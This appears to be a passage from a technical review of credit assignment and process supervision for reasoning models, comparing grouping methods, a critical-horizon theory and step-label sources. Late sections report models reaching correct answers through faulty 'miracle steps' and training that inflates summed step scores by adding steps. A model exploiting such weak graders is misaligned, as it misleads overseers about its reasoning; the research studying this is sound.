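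In the mug example, suppose attempts 1, 2 and 4 all get a mug and wash it at the same sink. Two of them succeed, so the sink's value is 2/3 if we ignore the discount. Picking up the mug at the counter leads to the sink, so its value is also 2/3. Opening the drawer leads to the sink in attempt 2 and to failure in attempt 3, so its value is 1/3. The counter's value is the average over the three visits, 4/9. Picking up the mug therefore gets a credit of +0.22, and opening the drawer gets −0.11.

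Attempt 4 never reached the counter, but its failure after the sink lowered the counter's value from 2/3 to 4/9. This effect, called bootstrapping, spreads grouping errors as well as information. If attempt 4 reached the sink with only two of its 50 steps left, its situation differed from that of the other attempts, and its failure is weak evidence about the counter. GiGPO would still make an error at the sink, but the error would not affect the counter's value. Tasks with two objects carry a similar risk because the same room can appear before and after the first delivery, so the graph may contain a path to success that skips half the task.

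*Back to the Definition* also proves that GRAFT's credit has less error than GiGPO's for a finite number of attempts. The proof assumes that the errors in the graph's values are small compared with the noise in the returns, and wrong merges can break that assumption.

On ALFWorld with the 7B model, GRAFT reached 98.4%, compared with 95.3% for GraphGPO and 87.3% for SALT. The GraphGPO and SALT scores come from earlier papers. SALT scored below GiGPO's published 90.8%, so building a graph does not guarantee better results.

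An experiment with the 1.5B model shows that correct credit alone does not produce these scores. A basic version of GRAFT reached 96.1%, but without rescaling the value differences within each node, success fell to 71.3%, slightly below the published 72.8% for GRPO. The unscaled credit is the version that the theory justifies, and a likely reason it failed is that most value differences are too small to change the model much. On WebShop, using unscaled credit lowered the score by 8 points, but the score stayed well above GRPO's.

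The rescaling can amplify noise in the credit given to singletons. To avoid giving a lone step zero credit, GRAFT divides the step's credit by that credit's absolute value, which gives +1 or −1 however small the original credit was. A value difference of +0.001, which could easily be noise, then counts as much as one of +0.5.

Fan and Liu combine the two approaches in ProGPO. They compare actions only between steps with matching histories, and add half the estimated change in value as a separate credit (less when the comparison already gives a signal). When a group is small, they also use states with similar hidden states to estimate value. With the 1.5B model, ProGPO reached 90.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 87.8% for HGPO in the same study. A third of the steps still got no credit.

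ProGPO weights its value estimates by group size divided by the observed variance of the returns plus 0.001. Unlike HGPO's weights, these take uncertainty into account, but they are too large for small groups whose returns happen to agree. If returns are 0 or 1, a group of three failures has an observed variance of zero and gets a weight of 3,000, while a group of 20 with equally many successes and failures gets a weight of about 80. The smaller group provides much weaker evidence about the value, yet it would almost entirely determine the estimate.

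### Small models in worlds that repeat themselves

Methods that group states suit ALFWorld and WebShop unusually well because observations in these environments recur so often. In question answering with a search engine, GRAFT had no fixed descriptions to match, so it merged texts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9. With the 7B model, it averaged 48.6% on seven question sets, against 47.2% for GiGPO. Its corresponding lead on ALFWorld was 7.6 points. Mathematical solutions suit these methods even less, because once two solutions differ, their texts never match again.

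Using hidden states doesn't necessarily solve this. Wang and colleagues note that when all observations look alike, as with nearly identical Sokoban grids, BIPACE puts them in one group and the step-level comparison no longer serves its purpose. Partial solutions to one problem, such as A and D in the pencil example, can be just as similar. Fan and Liu also warn that nearby hidden states can have different expected returns.

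All the trained models in these studies have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems have. It is unclear whether better grouping matters less as models improve. HGPO's advantage over GiGPO almost disappeared at 7 billion parameters, but GRAFT still led GiGPO by 9.4 points with Qwen3-8B, a newer model. The extra computation is unlikely to be an obstacle, because these methods reuse existing attempts. BIPACE's extra pass through the model takes 11% of the training iteration time, and the other methods add about 1% or less.

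Success rates also measure credit only indirectly, since training can succeed despite single-step errors that would mislead an overseer. In simulations like these, a researcher can test credit directly if the environment is deterministic. The researcher restores a state by replaying the actions that led to it, then lets the agent continue many times and counts the successes. With 100 continuations from each state, the standard error of a value is at most 0.05. Checking 100 pairs of merged states takes 20,000 continuations, about as many as the 19,200 attempts in a typical training run of 150 iterations.

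## How far apart can the judged steps be?

The methods in the last two sections merged states from different solutions or attempts. An overseer can also save work within a single solution by judging several steps as one, but then it can't tell which of them deserves the credit. Emadi argues that these merged stretches have a maximum length because a step's influence fades as the solution goes on, but nobody seems to have measured this limit on real reasoning text. In training experiments, moderate merging has usually helped a little, though one method worked best with segments only about three tokens long.

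### What longer stretches gain

A state's value is the average value of the states that follow it, so the expected credit of a step is zero before the policy writes it. The credits of different steps are therefore uncorrelated over the solutions the policy writes, and their variances add up to the variance of the final grade. That variance is 0.25 for a question with a value of 0.5, so in solutions of 100 steps, the typical (root-mean-square) credit of a step is $\sqrt{0.25/100} = 0.05$. With 8 rollouts per state, the noise in a credit is about 0.25, five times as large.

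Judging $c$ steps as one multiplies the typical credit by $\sqrt{c}$. If the overseer moves the saved rollouts to the remaining boundaries, the noise also falls by a factor of $\sqrt{c}$. With $H$ steps and a budget of $b$ rollouts per step, credit and noise become equal at

$$c = \sqrt{2H/b}.$$

For 100 steps and 8 rollouts per step, the formula gives stretches of 5 steps with 40 rollouts at each boundary. At that length, the typical credit and the noise are both 0.11. For 40 steps, the stretches are about 3 steps long. These lengths are somewhat cautious, because noise is lower where values are near 0 or 1, and because a few decisive steps often account for most of the credit and stand out from the noise sooner.

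### How the influence of a step fades

In a simple model, a solution is always either on track or off track, each further step switches its state with probability $p$, and the solution succeeds if it ends on track. If one solution is on track and another is off track with $k$ steps left, their chances of success differ by $(1-2p)^k$. With $p = 0.05$, the difference is 0.35 at 10 steps from the end, 0.12 at 20 and 0.005 at 50. The difference exceeds two standard errors only within about 8 steps of the end with 8 rollouts from each state, and within about 28 steps with 800.

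Emadi generalises this example with the $\chi^2$-divergence, a measure of how easily samples can tell a distribution $P$ from a distribution $Q$:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_z \frac{(P(z)-Q(z))^2}{Q(z)}.$$

The contraction coefficient $\eta$ of a step is the largest fraction of this divergence that can survive the step, over all pairs of starting distributions. If $\eta$ is 0, the step erases all information about the past, and if it is 1, some differences can survive in full. In the two-state example, $\eta = (1-2p)^2$, which is 0.81 for $p = 0.05$.

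Now suppose that step $t$ of an $H$-step solution is either sound or faulty, and that the distributions of abstract states right after it differ by a divergence of $\Delta^2$ between the two cases. If the groups form a lumpable chain and no later step has a coefficient above $\eta$, the final grades differ by a divergence of at most $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$. To tell the two cases apart with error probabilities that add up to at most $\epsilon$, the overseer then needs

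$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

independent grades. Solving for the distance gives what Emadi calls the critical horizon, the number of steps that a given number of grades can reach back:

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

With a million grades and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, the horizon is about 110 steps at $\eta = 0.9$ and about 32 at $\eta = 0.7$. In the two-state example, these values of $\eta$ correspond to switching probabilities of 2.6% and 8%, so a fairly small change in the policy shortens the horizon by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of grades adds only 6.6 steps at $\eta = 0.9$ and 2 steps at $\eta = 0.7$.

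An effect beyond the horizon is also very small. At 110 steps in this example, success rates near one half differ by at most 0.0005. If credit means the change in the chance of success, an overseer makes only a small error by treating such an effect as zero.

Fatal errors are a bigger problem. If each step has a 10% chance of ruining the solution for good, $\eta$ is again 0.9. With 40 steps left, a fatal error lowers the chance of success from 1.5% to zero. The credit is tiny because the policy would probably have failed later anyway, but the same error would lower a highly reliable policy's chance of success from nearly 100% to zero.

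The horizon is an upper limit, because the bound gives the most divergence that can survive and the actual amount may be much smaller. One of Emadi's examples is a made-up table of transition probabilities between "on track", "minor error" and "fatal error". A general formula gives $\eta \le 0.7$ for this table, and hence the 32 steps. But with the table's actual probabilities, the difference in success between "on track" and "fatal error" shrinks to 60% of its previous size at every step, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.36 and a reach of about 11 steps.

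### Where to put the checkpoints

At a checkpoint, a person or program judges the partial solution directly. A step's influence then has to last only until the next checkpoint, so the hardest step to judge is the one at the start of the longest gap. Emadi shows that even spacing is best if all steps have the same coefficient. With $m$ evenly spaced checkpoints, the longest gap is $H/(m+1)$ steps, rounded up. Zhang reports a set-up in which software agents averaged about 64 turns per task. At $\eta = 0.7$ per turn, with a million grades and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ as before, one checkpoint halfway would bring every turn within the horizon.

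When influence fades at different rates across stages, Emadi measures distance by adding up $\ln(1/\eta_t)$ over the stages. A greedy rule puts each checkpoint as late as possible without letting the sum since the last one exceed $\ln(n\Delta^2) - 2\ln(1-\epsilon)$. In one example with 50 stages, $\eta_t$ is 0.6 for the first 11 and 0.95 for the rest. With $n = 1{,}000$ grades, $\Delta^2 = 0.3$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the limit is 5.9, and the rule puts a single checkpoint after stage 16. If the checkpoint were at the midpoint instead, the sum over the first half would exceed the limit.

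Emadi proves that no schedule within the limit uses fewer checkpoints than the greedy one. But the proof that a schedule within the limit makes every step distinguishable is faulty, because it treats a necessary condition as sufficient. A checker that approves everything would meet the condition at every checkpoint without distinguishing any of the steps.

Emadi also counts rollouts from the middle of a solution as a form of checkpoint, but rollouts do not restore influence that has faded. In the two-state example with $p = 0.05$ and 50 steps left, suppose a sound step puts the solution on track and a faulty one puts it off track. A direct check ten steps later finds the solution on track 35 percentage points more often after the sound step. Rollouts from that later point give an average value only half a percentage point higher after the sound step than after the faulty one. The final grades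 differ by the same amount, because the value right after a step equals the average of the values at any later point. More rollouts reduce the noise around this small difference but do not make it larger.

### Simulations and grade-school problems

Emadi tested the theory on artificial Markov chains and on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. In chains with ten states, the measured divergences matched the formula almost perfectly. This match was guaranteed because Emadi chose chains and starting distributions for which the bound holds with equality.

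Another simulation placed three checkpoints in 20 steps at $\eta = 0.9$. The worst-case error was 0.41 with even spacing and 0.69 to 0.77 with three other schedules. These figures equal $1 - 0.9^{L}$, where $L$ is the longest gap (5, 11 or 14 steps), so they too follow from the theory.

A third simulation tested how far back a classifier could identify the starting state from 1,000 outcomes. At $\eta = 0.7$, accuracy fell from 89% one step from the end to 50% (guessing) at about 23 steps, near the predicted horizon of 26. But a classifier using only one final state could get 88% right one step from the end, so the simulated classifier apparently used its 1,000 outcomes poorly. If success means ending in the original state, a good test would still be right about 78% of the time at 23 steps, so the accuracy it can achieve declines gradually and doesn't drop sharply at the horizon.

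Emadi scored the steps of 50 GSM8K solutions, each 23 to 48 steps long, with an automatic arithmetic check. Eight solutions had a wrong answer even though at least 80% of their steps passed, and in six of those eight, every step passed. The check could not detect errors in setting up the problem or extracting the final answer. The test illustrates Emadi's separate point that adding up step scores is a poor measure of a proof. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time, 99 are right on average, but all 100 are right in only 37% of solutions.

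The other GSM8K test measured correlation between rollouts. Neither test measured how a step's influence changes with distance, so the paper gives no contraction coefficient for any real reasoning model.

### Does coarser grouping cause the fading?

Emadi attributes the fading to grouping texts into abstract states. Full texts that differ at an early step stay different, so a later text always shows which earlier steps it contains. When texts are grouped, different pasts can lead to the same state, and Emadi writes that a coarser abstraction speeds up the loss of information. But the chance of success from a given text depends only on the text, the policy and the grader, so how an overseer groups texts in its records cannot change it.

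Suppose each solution in the two-state example is written entirely in words or entirely in symbols, and this choice doesn't affect success. One overseer records only whether a solution is on track, and another also records the notation. Both groupings are lumpable, and both predict the grades exactly. With $p = 0.05$, the first grouping has a coefficient of 0.81. The second has a coefficient of 1, because the notation never changes and solutions that differ in it remain distinguishable. With a million grades and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, the formula gives a horizon of 55 steps for the first overseer and an infinite one for the second, although the policy and the grades are the same.

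Each exact grouping thus gives an upper bound on the same quantity, and a coarser grouping gives a bound at least as tight. This is because any two distributions over the coarse groups have counterparts over the finer groups with the same divergence, and merging the finer groups after the step cannot increase the remaining divergence. The coarse grouping's smaller coefficient describes the fading more accurately, but the policy causes the fading by later recovering from old errors or making new ones.

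The information that inexact grouping destroys depends on the spread within each group, not on the number of steps that remain. If an overseer merges A with D from the pencil problem, no number of extra grades will separate them, however close they are to the end.

### Are rollouts from one prefix correlated?

Emadi also argues that extra rollouts soon stop helping, because rollouts from the same starting point tend to succeed or fail together. If every pair has correlation $\rho$, then $W$ rollouts are worth only

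$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1+(W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which is never more than $1/\rho$. At $\rho = 0.2$, 500 rollouts are worth 5. On GSM8K, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 and found that 16 rollouts per problem were worth 2.2. If this applied to a single prefix, an overseer could hardly measure its value at all.

Once the prefix is fixed, the policy samples each rollout afresh, so the grades are independent. Emadi assumes this independence when deriving the usual formula for the noise of an average, but drops the assumption for the limit on parallel rollouts, explaining that all continuations inherit any early error in the prefix. Such an error lowers the value that the rollouts measure, but their grades still vary independently around that value.

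The measured correlation of 0.49 probably reflects differences between problems. If half the problems in a set have a value of 0.85 and half have a value of 0.15, the grades of two rollouts of the same problem have a correlation of 0.49 across the set, even though the rollouts of each problem are independent. For any one of these problems, 16 rollouts give a standard error of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for two rollouts.

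Emadi's limit does hold for averages across problems. If an overseer wants to know whether a certain kind of step helps in general, more rollouts on the same few problems will soon add little information, and the overseer will need new problems. Rollouts from one prefix can also become dependent if the software reuses random numbers. Zhang notes that sharing random numbers between two branches can change the noise in their comparison, but not the quantity it estimates.

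Adding rollouts only slowly increases how far apart the judged steps can be, even when the rollouts are independent. An overseer who goes from 8 to 800 rollouts per prefix gains at most 44 steps at $\eta = 0.9$ and 13 at $\eta = 0.7$.

### When outcomes can replace step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict Emadi's. They prove that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data than process supervision as solutions get longer, if the data cover the behaviour of interest. Their learner sees $N$ solutions from one policy, each with only its total reward, and fits a reward for every step so that the sums match the totals. For any other policy, the predicted average reward is then off by at most a constant times

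$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of a pair's frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the old one.

Large errors on single steps could cancel in the total, which makes the proof difficult. Jia and colleagues rule this out for states that many paths pass through. Because what happens after such a state does not depend on the path that led there, errors before it that differed widely between paths would make the totals wrong too. So if the errors in the totals are small, the errors before and after each such state must be nearly constant across paths.

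The argument applies only when different paths can rejoin, which never happens in text. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when tokens are only added to a text, covering states amounts to covering whole solutions. Suppose a solution consists of 50 choices between two options, the data come from random choices, and the new policy always makes the same series of choices. If every prefix is a separate state, $C$ is $2^{50}$, about $10^{15}$. If there are only two distinct, equally common states at each step, $C$ is at most 4. A valid grouping of prefixes could therefore make the guarantee useful for text, provided that rewards and policies depend only on the group.

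Emadi writes that deep reasoning falls outside this result because coverage gets exponentially worse with length. That is true when errors are fatal. If the old policy avoids them 90% of the time at each step, a policy that never makes one reaches the end of 50 steps about 190 times as often. In the example where solutions can recover, coverage can stay good at any length, but influence still fades exponentially. Both theorems hold there because Emadi asks how many grades it takes to detect the effect of a single step, while Jia and colleagues ask how accurately a learner can predict the reward of a whole policy. Detecting an effect of 0.0005 takes about a million grades, but ignoring it changes the predicted reward by only 0.0005.

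The two papers also use the term "process supervision" differently. Jia and colleagues use it to mean observing the reward of each step, where the outcome is the sum of these rewards. Under a final-answer grader, every reward before the end is zero, so the step rewards add no information to the final grade. Emadi uses the term to mean labeling each step as valid or invalid. A person or proof checker has to supply these labels, and the theorem doesn't show that final grades can replace them.

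Outcome feedback can require exponentially more samples than feedback on each step, even when solutions are short. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct a two-step problem in which the number of samples needed with outcome feedback grows exponentially with $d$, the dimension of the reward function. With feedback on each step, a number that grows with $d^2$ is enough.

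Jia and colleagues also prove that using any policy's advantages as step rewards doesn't change which policy is best, whereas using its action values can lead the learner to a worse policy. In text, the result for advantages holds because a solution's credits add up to its grade minus the value of the question, wherever the overseer divides the solution into steps.

### From VinePPO to shorter segments

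Kazemnejad and colleagues developed VinePPO because PPO's value network performed poorly. VinePPO instead estimates values by running rollouts from the boundaries between steps. Emadi interprets the network's failure as the best possible response to outcomes that carry almost no information about early steps. But rollouts from the same policy, even one or three per state, gave estimates that worked fairly well in training. The outcomes therefore contained at least some information about early steps that the network had failed to learn.

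Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) return to a value network in *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, but use it only at the boundaries between segments. Every token in a segment gets the same credit. Their method, SAPO, cuts the text at the tokens where the model is most uncertain about what to write, by default the top 30%. The average segment is therefore only about 3.3 tokens long, far shorter than a usual reasoning step. Accuracy rose as they increased the share of boundary tokens from 10% to 30%, then gradually fell at higher shares.

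Gao and colleagues also ran SAPO with three other cutting rules. They used geometry problems (Geo3K) to train a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text as input, then tested it on Geo3K and two other sets. The table also includes their results for GRPO and PPO.

| How the method divides a solution | Geo3K | LogicVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (GRPO) | 51.6 | 45.9 | 44.8 |
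| Into single tokens (PPO) | 42.6 | 42.7 | 39.7 |
| At line breaks | 41.6 | 46.1 | 42.1 |
| At numbered steps | 41.6 | 48.1 | 42.8 |
| After a fixed number of improbable tokens | 44.4 | 45.0 | 41.6 |
| At the 30% most uncertain tokens | 52.8 | 47.3 | 45.8 |

The model scored 42.6% on Geo3K before training, and training with the reasoning cut at line breaks or numbered steps lowered that score slightly. GRPO beat the rules that cut at line breaks, numbered steps or improbable tokens on two of the three tests. SAPO's standard rule beat GRPO by only 1.0 to 1.4 points.

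Even this small lead depends on how SAPO corrects for changes in the model since it wrote a solution. Training methods of this kind make such a correction, and SAPO averages it over each segment. With a separate correction for each token, SAPO scored below GRPO on all three tests, so segment-level credit alone did not beat giving the whole solution a single credit.

The improbable-token rule comes from an earlier method, SPO (segment policy optimization). On text-only grade-school mathematics problems, SAPO scored 4.1 points higher than VinePPO and 6.0 points higher than SPO. On text-only competition problems, it scored 2.6 points higher than VinePPO and 4.8 points higher than SPO. These gaps are weak evidence about the best segment length, because the VinePPO and SPO scores come from earlier papers and the methods differ in more than their segments.

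### Merging the labels of neighbouring steps

Process reward models allow a more direct test of step length, because researchers can merge the labels before training. Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, noticed that consecutive steps often repeat the same information. They merge neighbouring steps and give the merged step the label of its last member. They train the reward model on the longest merged steps first and single steps last, then use it to score single steps at test time.

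Hu and colleagues merged pairs of steps from a public human-labelled set and trained reward models on the result. They used these models to pick the best of 8, 16, 32 or 64 candidate solutions. Average accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.4 points in all 12 comparisons, which covered two base models, three training objectives and two test sets. With an objective that ranks steps against each other, merging up to four steps brought no gain on altered grade-school problems and lowered accuracy on competition problems. Hu and colleagues recommend merging two or three steps.

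One of the paper's examples shows that even three steps can be too many to merge. In a seven-step solution, step 4 is wrong, steps 5 and 6 are correct, and step 7 is wrong again. Merging in pairs puts steps 3 and 4 under the label "wrong", so the first error remains visible. Merging in threes puts steps 4 to 6 under the label "correct", because the solution has recovered by step 6. The single-step labels remain in the training data, but the merged label contradicts the one for step 4.

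The comparison also doesn't show what caused the gains. Merged steps add training data, and no control model was trained for equally long on the original steps alone. All the results measure how well the models pick good final answers. In the SCOPE experiments on merging across solutions, that measure barely changed even when the ability to find errors dropped sharply.

### Groups of actions for agents

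*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares units of three sizes for agents: whole attempts, single steps and groups of consecutive actions. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse examples. Two earlier methods are ETO, which compares whole attempts, and IPR, which compares what follows each single step. The paper's method, HPL, uses both kinds of comparison and adds one between groups of actions. It also trains on short groups with clear differences before harder ones.

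The next table gives average scores on ALFWorld, WebShop and InterCode-SQL, a set of database tasks, over three training runs.

| Units compared | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attempts (ETO) | 55.4 | 63.5 |
| Single steps (IPR) | 55.5 | 63.8 |
| HPL with three equal groups per attempt | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| HPL with groups of three actions | 56.7 | 66.3 |
| HPL with groups cut where the model is uncertain | 57.0 | 66.9 |
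| HPL with sub-tasks identified by GPT-4o | 59.4 | 67.3 |

Judging single steps instead of whole attempts made almost no difference. Adding groups of actions helped under every rule for dividing the attempts, and sub-tasks identified by a language model worked best. For the small model, three equal groups came within a point of that result, although this division doesn't depend on what the actions mean.

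The order of training accounts for part of HPL's lead over IPR. In a separate comparison, the 7B model scored 67.8 with the easy-to-hard order and 65.3 when it trained on all groups from the start. That 2.5-point difference is more than half of HPL's lead. For the 1.5B model, the order contributed about a third of the lead.

Longer groups of actions help because they tend to have larger effects and leave fewer values to estimate. Gao and colleagues attribute the benefit of groups partly to less noisy rewards, but they estimate each group's reward from 5 rollouts at its end, which gives a standard error of up to 0.22 regardless of how many actions the group contains.

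Their theorem on the trade-off between bias and noise gives a formula for the group length, which depends on a discount below 1. With a discount of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1, an allowed bias of 0.1 and a DPO strength parameter of 0.1, the formula gives a group length of 528 steps. The theorem applies only to groups shorter than the whole attempt, and ALFWorld attempts in the previous section's experiments had at most 50 steps.

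## Does an equal chance of success mean equally sound reasoning?

The groupings so far aim at accurate values, but an overseer can't tell from even a perfectly accurate value whether the reasoning is right. In the pencil problem, C is a sound step and D contains a false total, yet the policy succeeds from both 60% of the time. A rule that groups texts only by value must therefore allow C and D in the same group, however many rollouts the overseer runs. On hard problems, solutions with correct answers often contain faulty steps, and a step scorer trained on success rates can miss nearly all of those steps. An overseer who cares about soundness needs a second label for each step, from a person or a checker, and that label has its own weaknesses.

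### What value-based training does with an error

Suppose the policy began every solution with either C or D. The question would then have a value of 0.60 and both first steps would get zero credit, so training would not favor the sound one. In the original example the policy can also write A, so training discourages D. But it discourages C just as strongly, and it stops discouraging D once the policy has learned to correct the false total every time. A policy can raise its success rate by making fewer errors or by recovering from more of them, and value-based credit does not distinguish between the two.

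An error can even earn positive credit. A fifth partial solution, E, reads "15 × 20 = 320 and 15 × 4 = 40, so there are 360 pencils." Both products are wrong (they should be 300 and 60), but the errors cancel, and the policy will probably continue much as it does from A.

| Partial solution | Correct so far? | Value | Credit of the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| C | yes | 0.60 | −0.10 |
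| D | no | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| E | no | 0.80 | +0.10 |

Giving D its own group would not change its credit, because D's value is also 0.60. On-policy bisimulation, which compares the whole future course of the solutions, separates C from D if their chances of success develop differently, but it can still merge A with E. A finer grouping helps only if it separates solutions by whether their steps so far are correct, and if the overseer then scores the sound and unsound groups differently.

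### Two kinds of step label

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on answers, using grade-school problems. Their annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake. A major mistake was a step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. All steps before the first one counted as correct, and that step and all later ones as incorrect. By this definition, D and E are wrong from the first step.

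Feedback on final answers and feedback on steps led to similar rates of wrong answers, but rewarding final answers directly could leave more faulty reasoning. When reinforcement learning rewarded final answers directly in a model that had not trained on human-written solutions, at best 12.4% of the solutions with correct answers contained a faulty step. The rate was 5.5% when the reward came from a reward model trained on final grades, and 3.8% for reinforcement learning with step feedback. These rates are imprecise, and the 12.4% could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether one annotator or both had to find an error.

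One result from Uesato and colleagues suggests that the two labels nearly coincide on easy problems. A reward model trained only on final grades made predictions that agreed better with the human step labels than with the grades themselves, probably because a visible mistake is the best available sign that a short solution will fail. They warn that this may depend on the dataset.

Lightman and colleagues then built PRM800K, a much larger dataset of human step labels for competition problems. Math-Shepherd's rollout labels are far cheaper, but they depend on the model that completes the solutions. A correct step can look wrong if the model is too weak to finish the problem, and an error can look correct if the model repairs it.

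In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team measured the consequences. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions both with 8 rollouts per step and with a 72-billion-parameter language model as judge. They then trained a reward model on each set of labels and a third model on PRM800K. The F1 scores come from ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step.

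| Source of the labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | F1, grade-school problems | F1, hardest problems | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 65.9 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 65.3 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (264,000 solutions) | 64.9 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels did best on easy problems and worst on hard ones, where a sound step often has a low value. On the hardest problems, the model trained on rollout labels accepted 54% of sound solutions, compared with 86% for the model trained on human labels. It also found the first error less often, at 12% compared with 30%.

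The three models rank in the opposite order when they are used to pick the best of 8 solutions, though the differences are small and a majority vote scored 66.2, above all three. The reversal makes sense because solutions in this test are graded only on their final answers. Marking down a correct answer for a faulty derivation therefore doesn't raise a reward model's score and may lower it.

For their final reward models, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the judge and the rollouts located the first error at the same step. About 40% of the data passed this filter, and training on it worked about as well as training on all the judge's labels. The filter would discard a solution that starts with D, since the judge would mark the first step wrong and the rollouts would not, so it removes many of the cases in which soundness and value differ. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model still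 reached an F1 of 73.5.

### Using both labels

*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) compared a correctness scorer with a value scorer on PRMBench, a test of error detection. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a language model planted the errors in this test and people then checked them. The correctness scorer was better at detecting errors early in a solution, and the value scorer was better at detecting later ones.

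The value scorer's pattern is expected, because an early error barely changes the chance of success when the policy has many steps left to recover, while an error near the end can decide the outcome. Planted errors may differ from those models make naturally, so the point at which one scorer overtakes the other may not be the same for natural errors.

BiRM, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, trains one network to predict both labels. A language model supplies the correctness labels and rollouts supply the values. The score of a partial solution is

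$$f = g + \beta h,$$

where $g$ is the estimated correctness of the steps so far, $h$ is the estimated value and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. With perfect estimates and $\beta = 1$, C scores 1.60, E scores 0.80 and D scores 0.60. Value alone would put E above C.

With a 7-billion-parameter model and 512 candidate solutions per problem, BiRM picked a correct answer for 63.4% of a set of competition problems. The correctness scorer alone reached 58.4%, and a Math-Shepherd-style value scorer reached 60.4%. These tests again count only final answers, so they show that the two labels carry different information about success, but not that the chosen solutions are sounder.

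### How often do correct answers hide faulty steps?

The Qwen team had people check solutions in which a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model reached the correct answer, and found that process errors were more common on harder problems. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a correct answer and a faulty step, only 7 of them for grade-school problems. Based on the accuracies Zhang and colleagues report for each part of the test, a reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels identified the error in about 4% of these solutions, compared with 33% for the same base model trained on human labels and 56% for the team's own 7-billion-parameter model.

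The 4% figure follows almost directly from how the labels work. If a solution reached the right answer, success was possible from every one of its partial solutions. A single success is enough for a hard label to mark a step as correct, so every step in such a solution will usually be marked correct.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers. Within 1,024 attempts per problem, it found a correct answer to 58% of the problems in one competition but a sound solution to only 27%. They sorted the unsound solutions into six types. In some, the model generalised from a few cases or divided by a quantity without checking that it wasn't zero. In others, errors happened to cancel, as in E. Others contained "miracle steps", which are jumps to the right expression after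 a derivation that doesn't lead there.

To test larger models, they collected 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. The reasoning was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the selection favours problems that invite such shortcuts, these shares don't show how often correct answers rest on faulty reasoning in ordinary use.

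A more recent study suggests that serious cases are now much rarer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to very hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (16%) contained a false statement. But in 8 of these the model repaired the error or made it in a line of thought it later dropped, in 7 the error concerned a side remark, and in 7 it was a slip that didn't affect the answer. The argument for the answer itself failed in only 2. The rate is therefore 16% or 1%, depending on what the overseer counts as unsound, and a repaired D would count only toward the 16%.

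### How reliable are correctness labels?

Definitions of a faulty step vary too. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs a language-model judge to treat skipped steps and unsupported claims as flaws, even when the final answer is correct. Yeadon and colleagues do not count a plausible claim as an error merely because its justification is incomplete. Even with a shared definition, their human and AI annotators agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a first faulty step, they chose the same one about half the time.

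Labels meant to mark whether reasoning is correct can also end up marking whether the final answer is correct. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight language models to check the solutions, first without the reference answer and then with it. With the answer, the models' error detection rate rose by 30 percentage points on solutions with a wrong final answer. On the 24 solutions that had a correct final answer but contained a false statement, the rate showed no sign of improvement, and the estimate fell by 8 points. The prompt had warned the models that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning.

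In a further experiment, the checkers saw the same flawed solutions, but the prompt presented each solution's own wrong answer as the known correct one. The detection rate was 66 points lower than when the prompt gave the true answer. When a checker had previously located the first error exactly, it now approved the solution 55% of the time. To get a second label that is independent of the outcome, an overseer should therefore collect it without showing the checker the answer. The checker must then rely on its own ability, which varied widely. The best of the eight, Claude Fable 5, found an error in 73% of the flawed solutions and raised a false alarm on 4% of the sound ones, while the weakest did little better than chance.

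### What happens when a model trains on flawed step scores

Training optimizes step scores more strongly than selection does, because the model can learn to write whatever scores well. When Cheng and colleagues trained on the sum of step scores, training collapsed, so they proposed using the minimum instead. In their method, PURE, every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and the steps after it get zero. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7. Their sum is 1.9, and an extra "thinking" step with a score of 0.9 would raise it to 2.8. The minimum would stay at −0.5, so the model gains nothing by adding the step.

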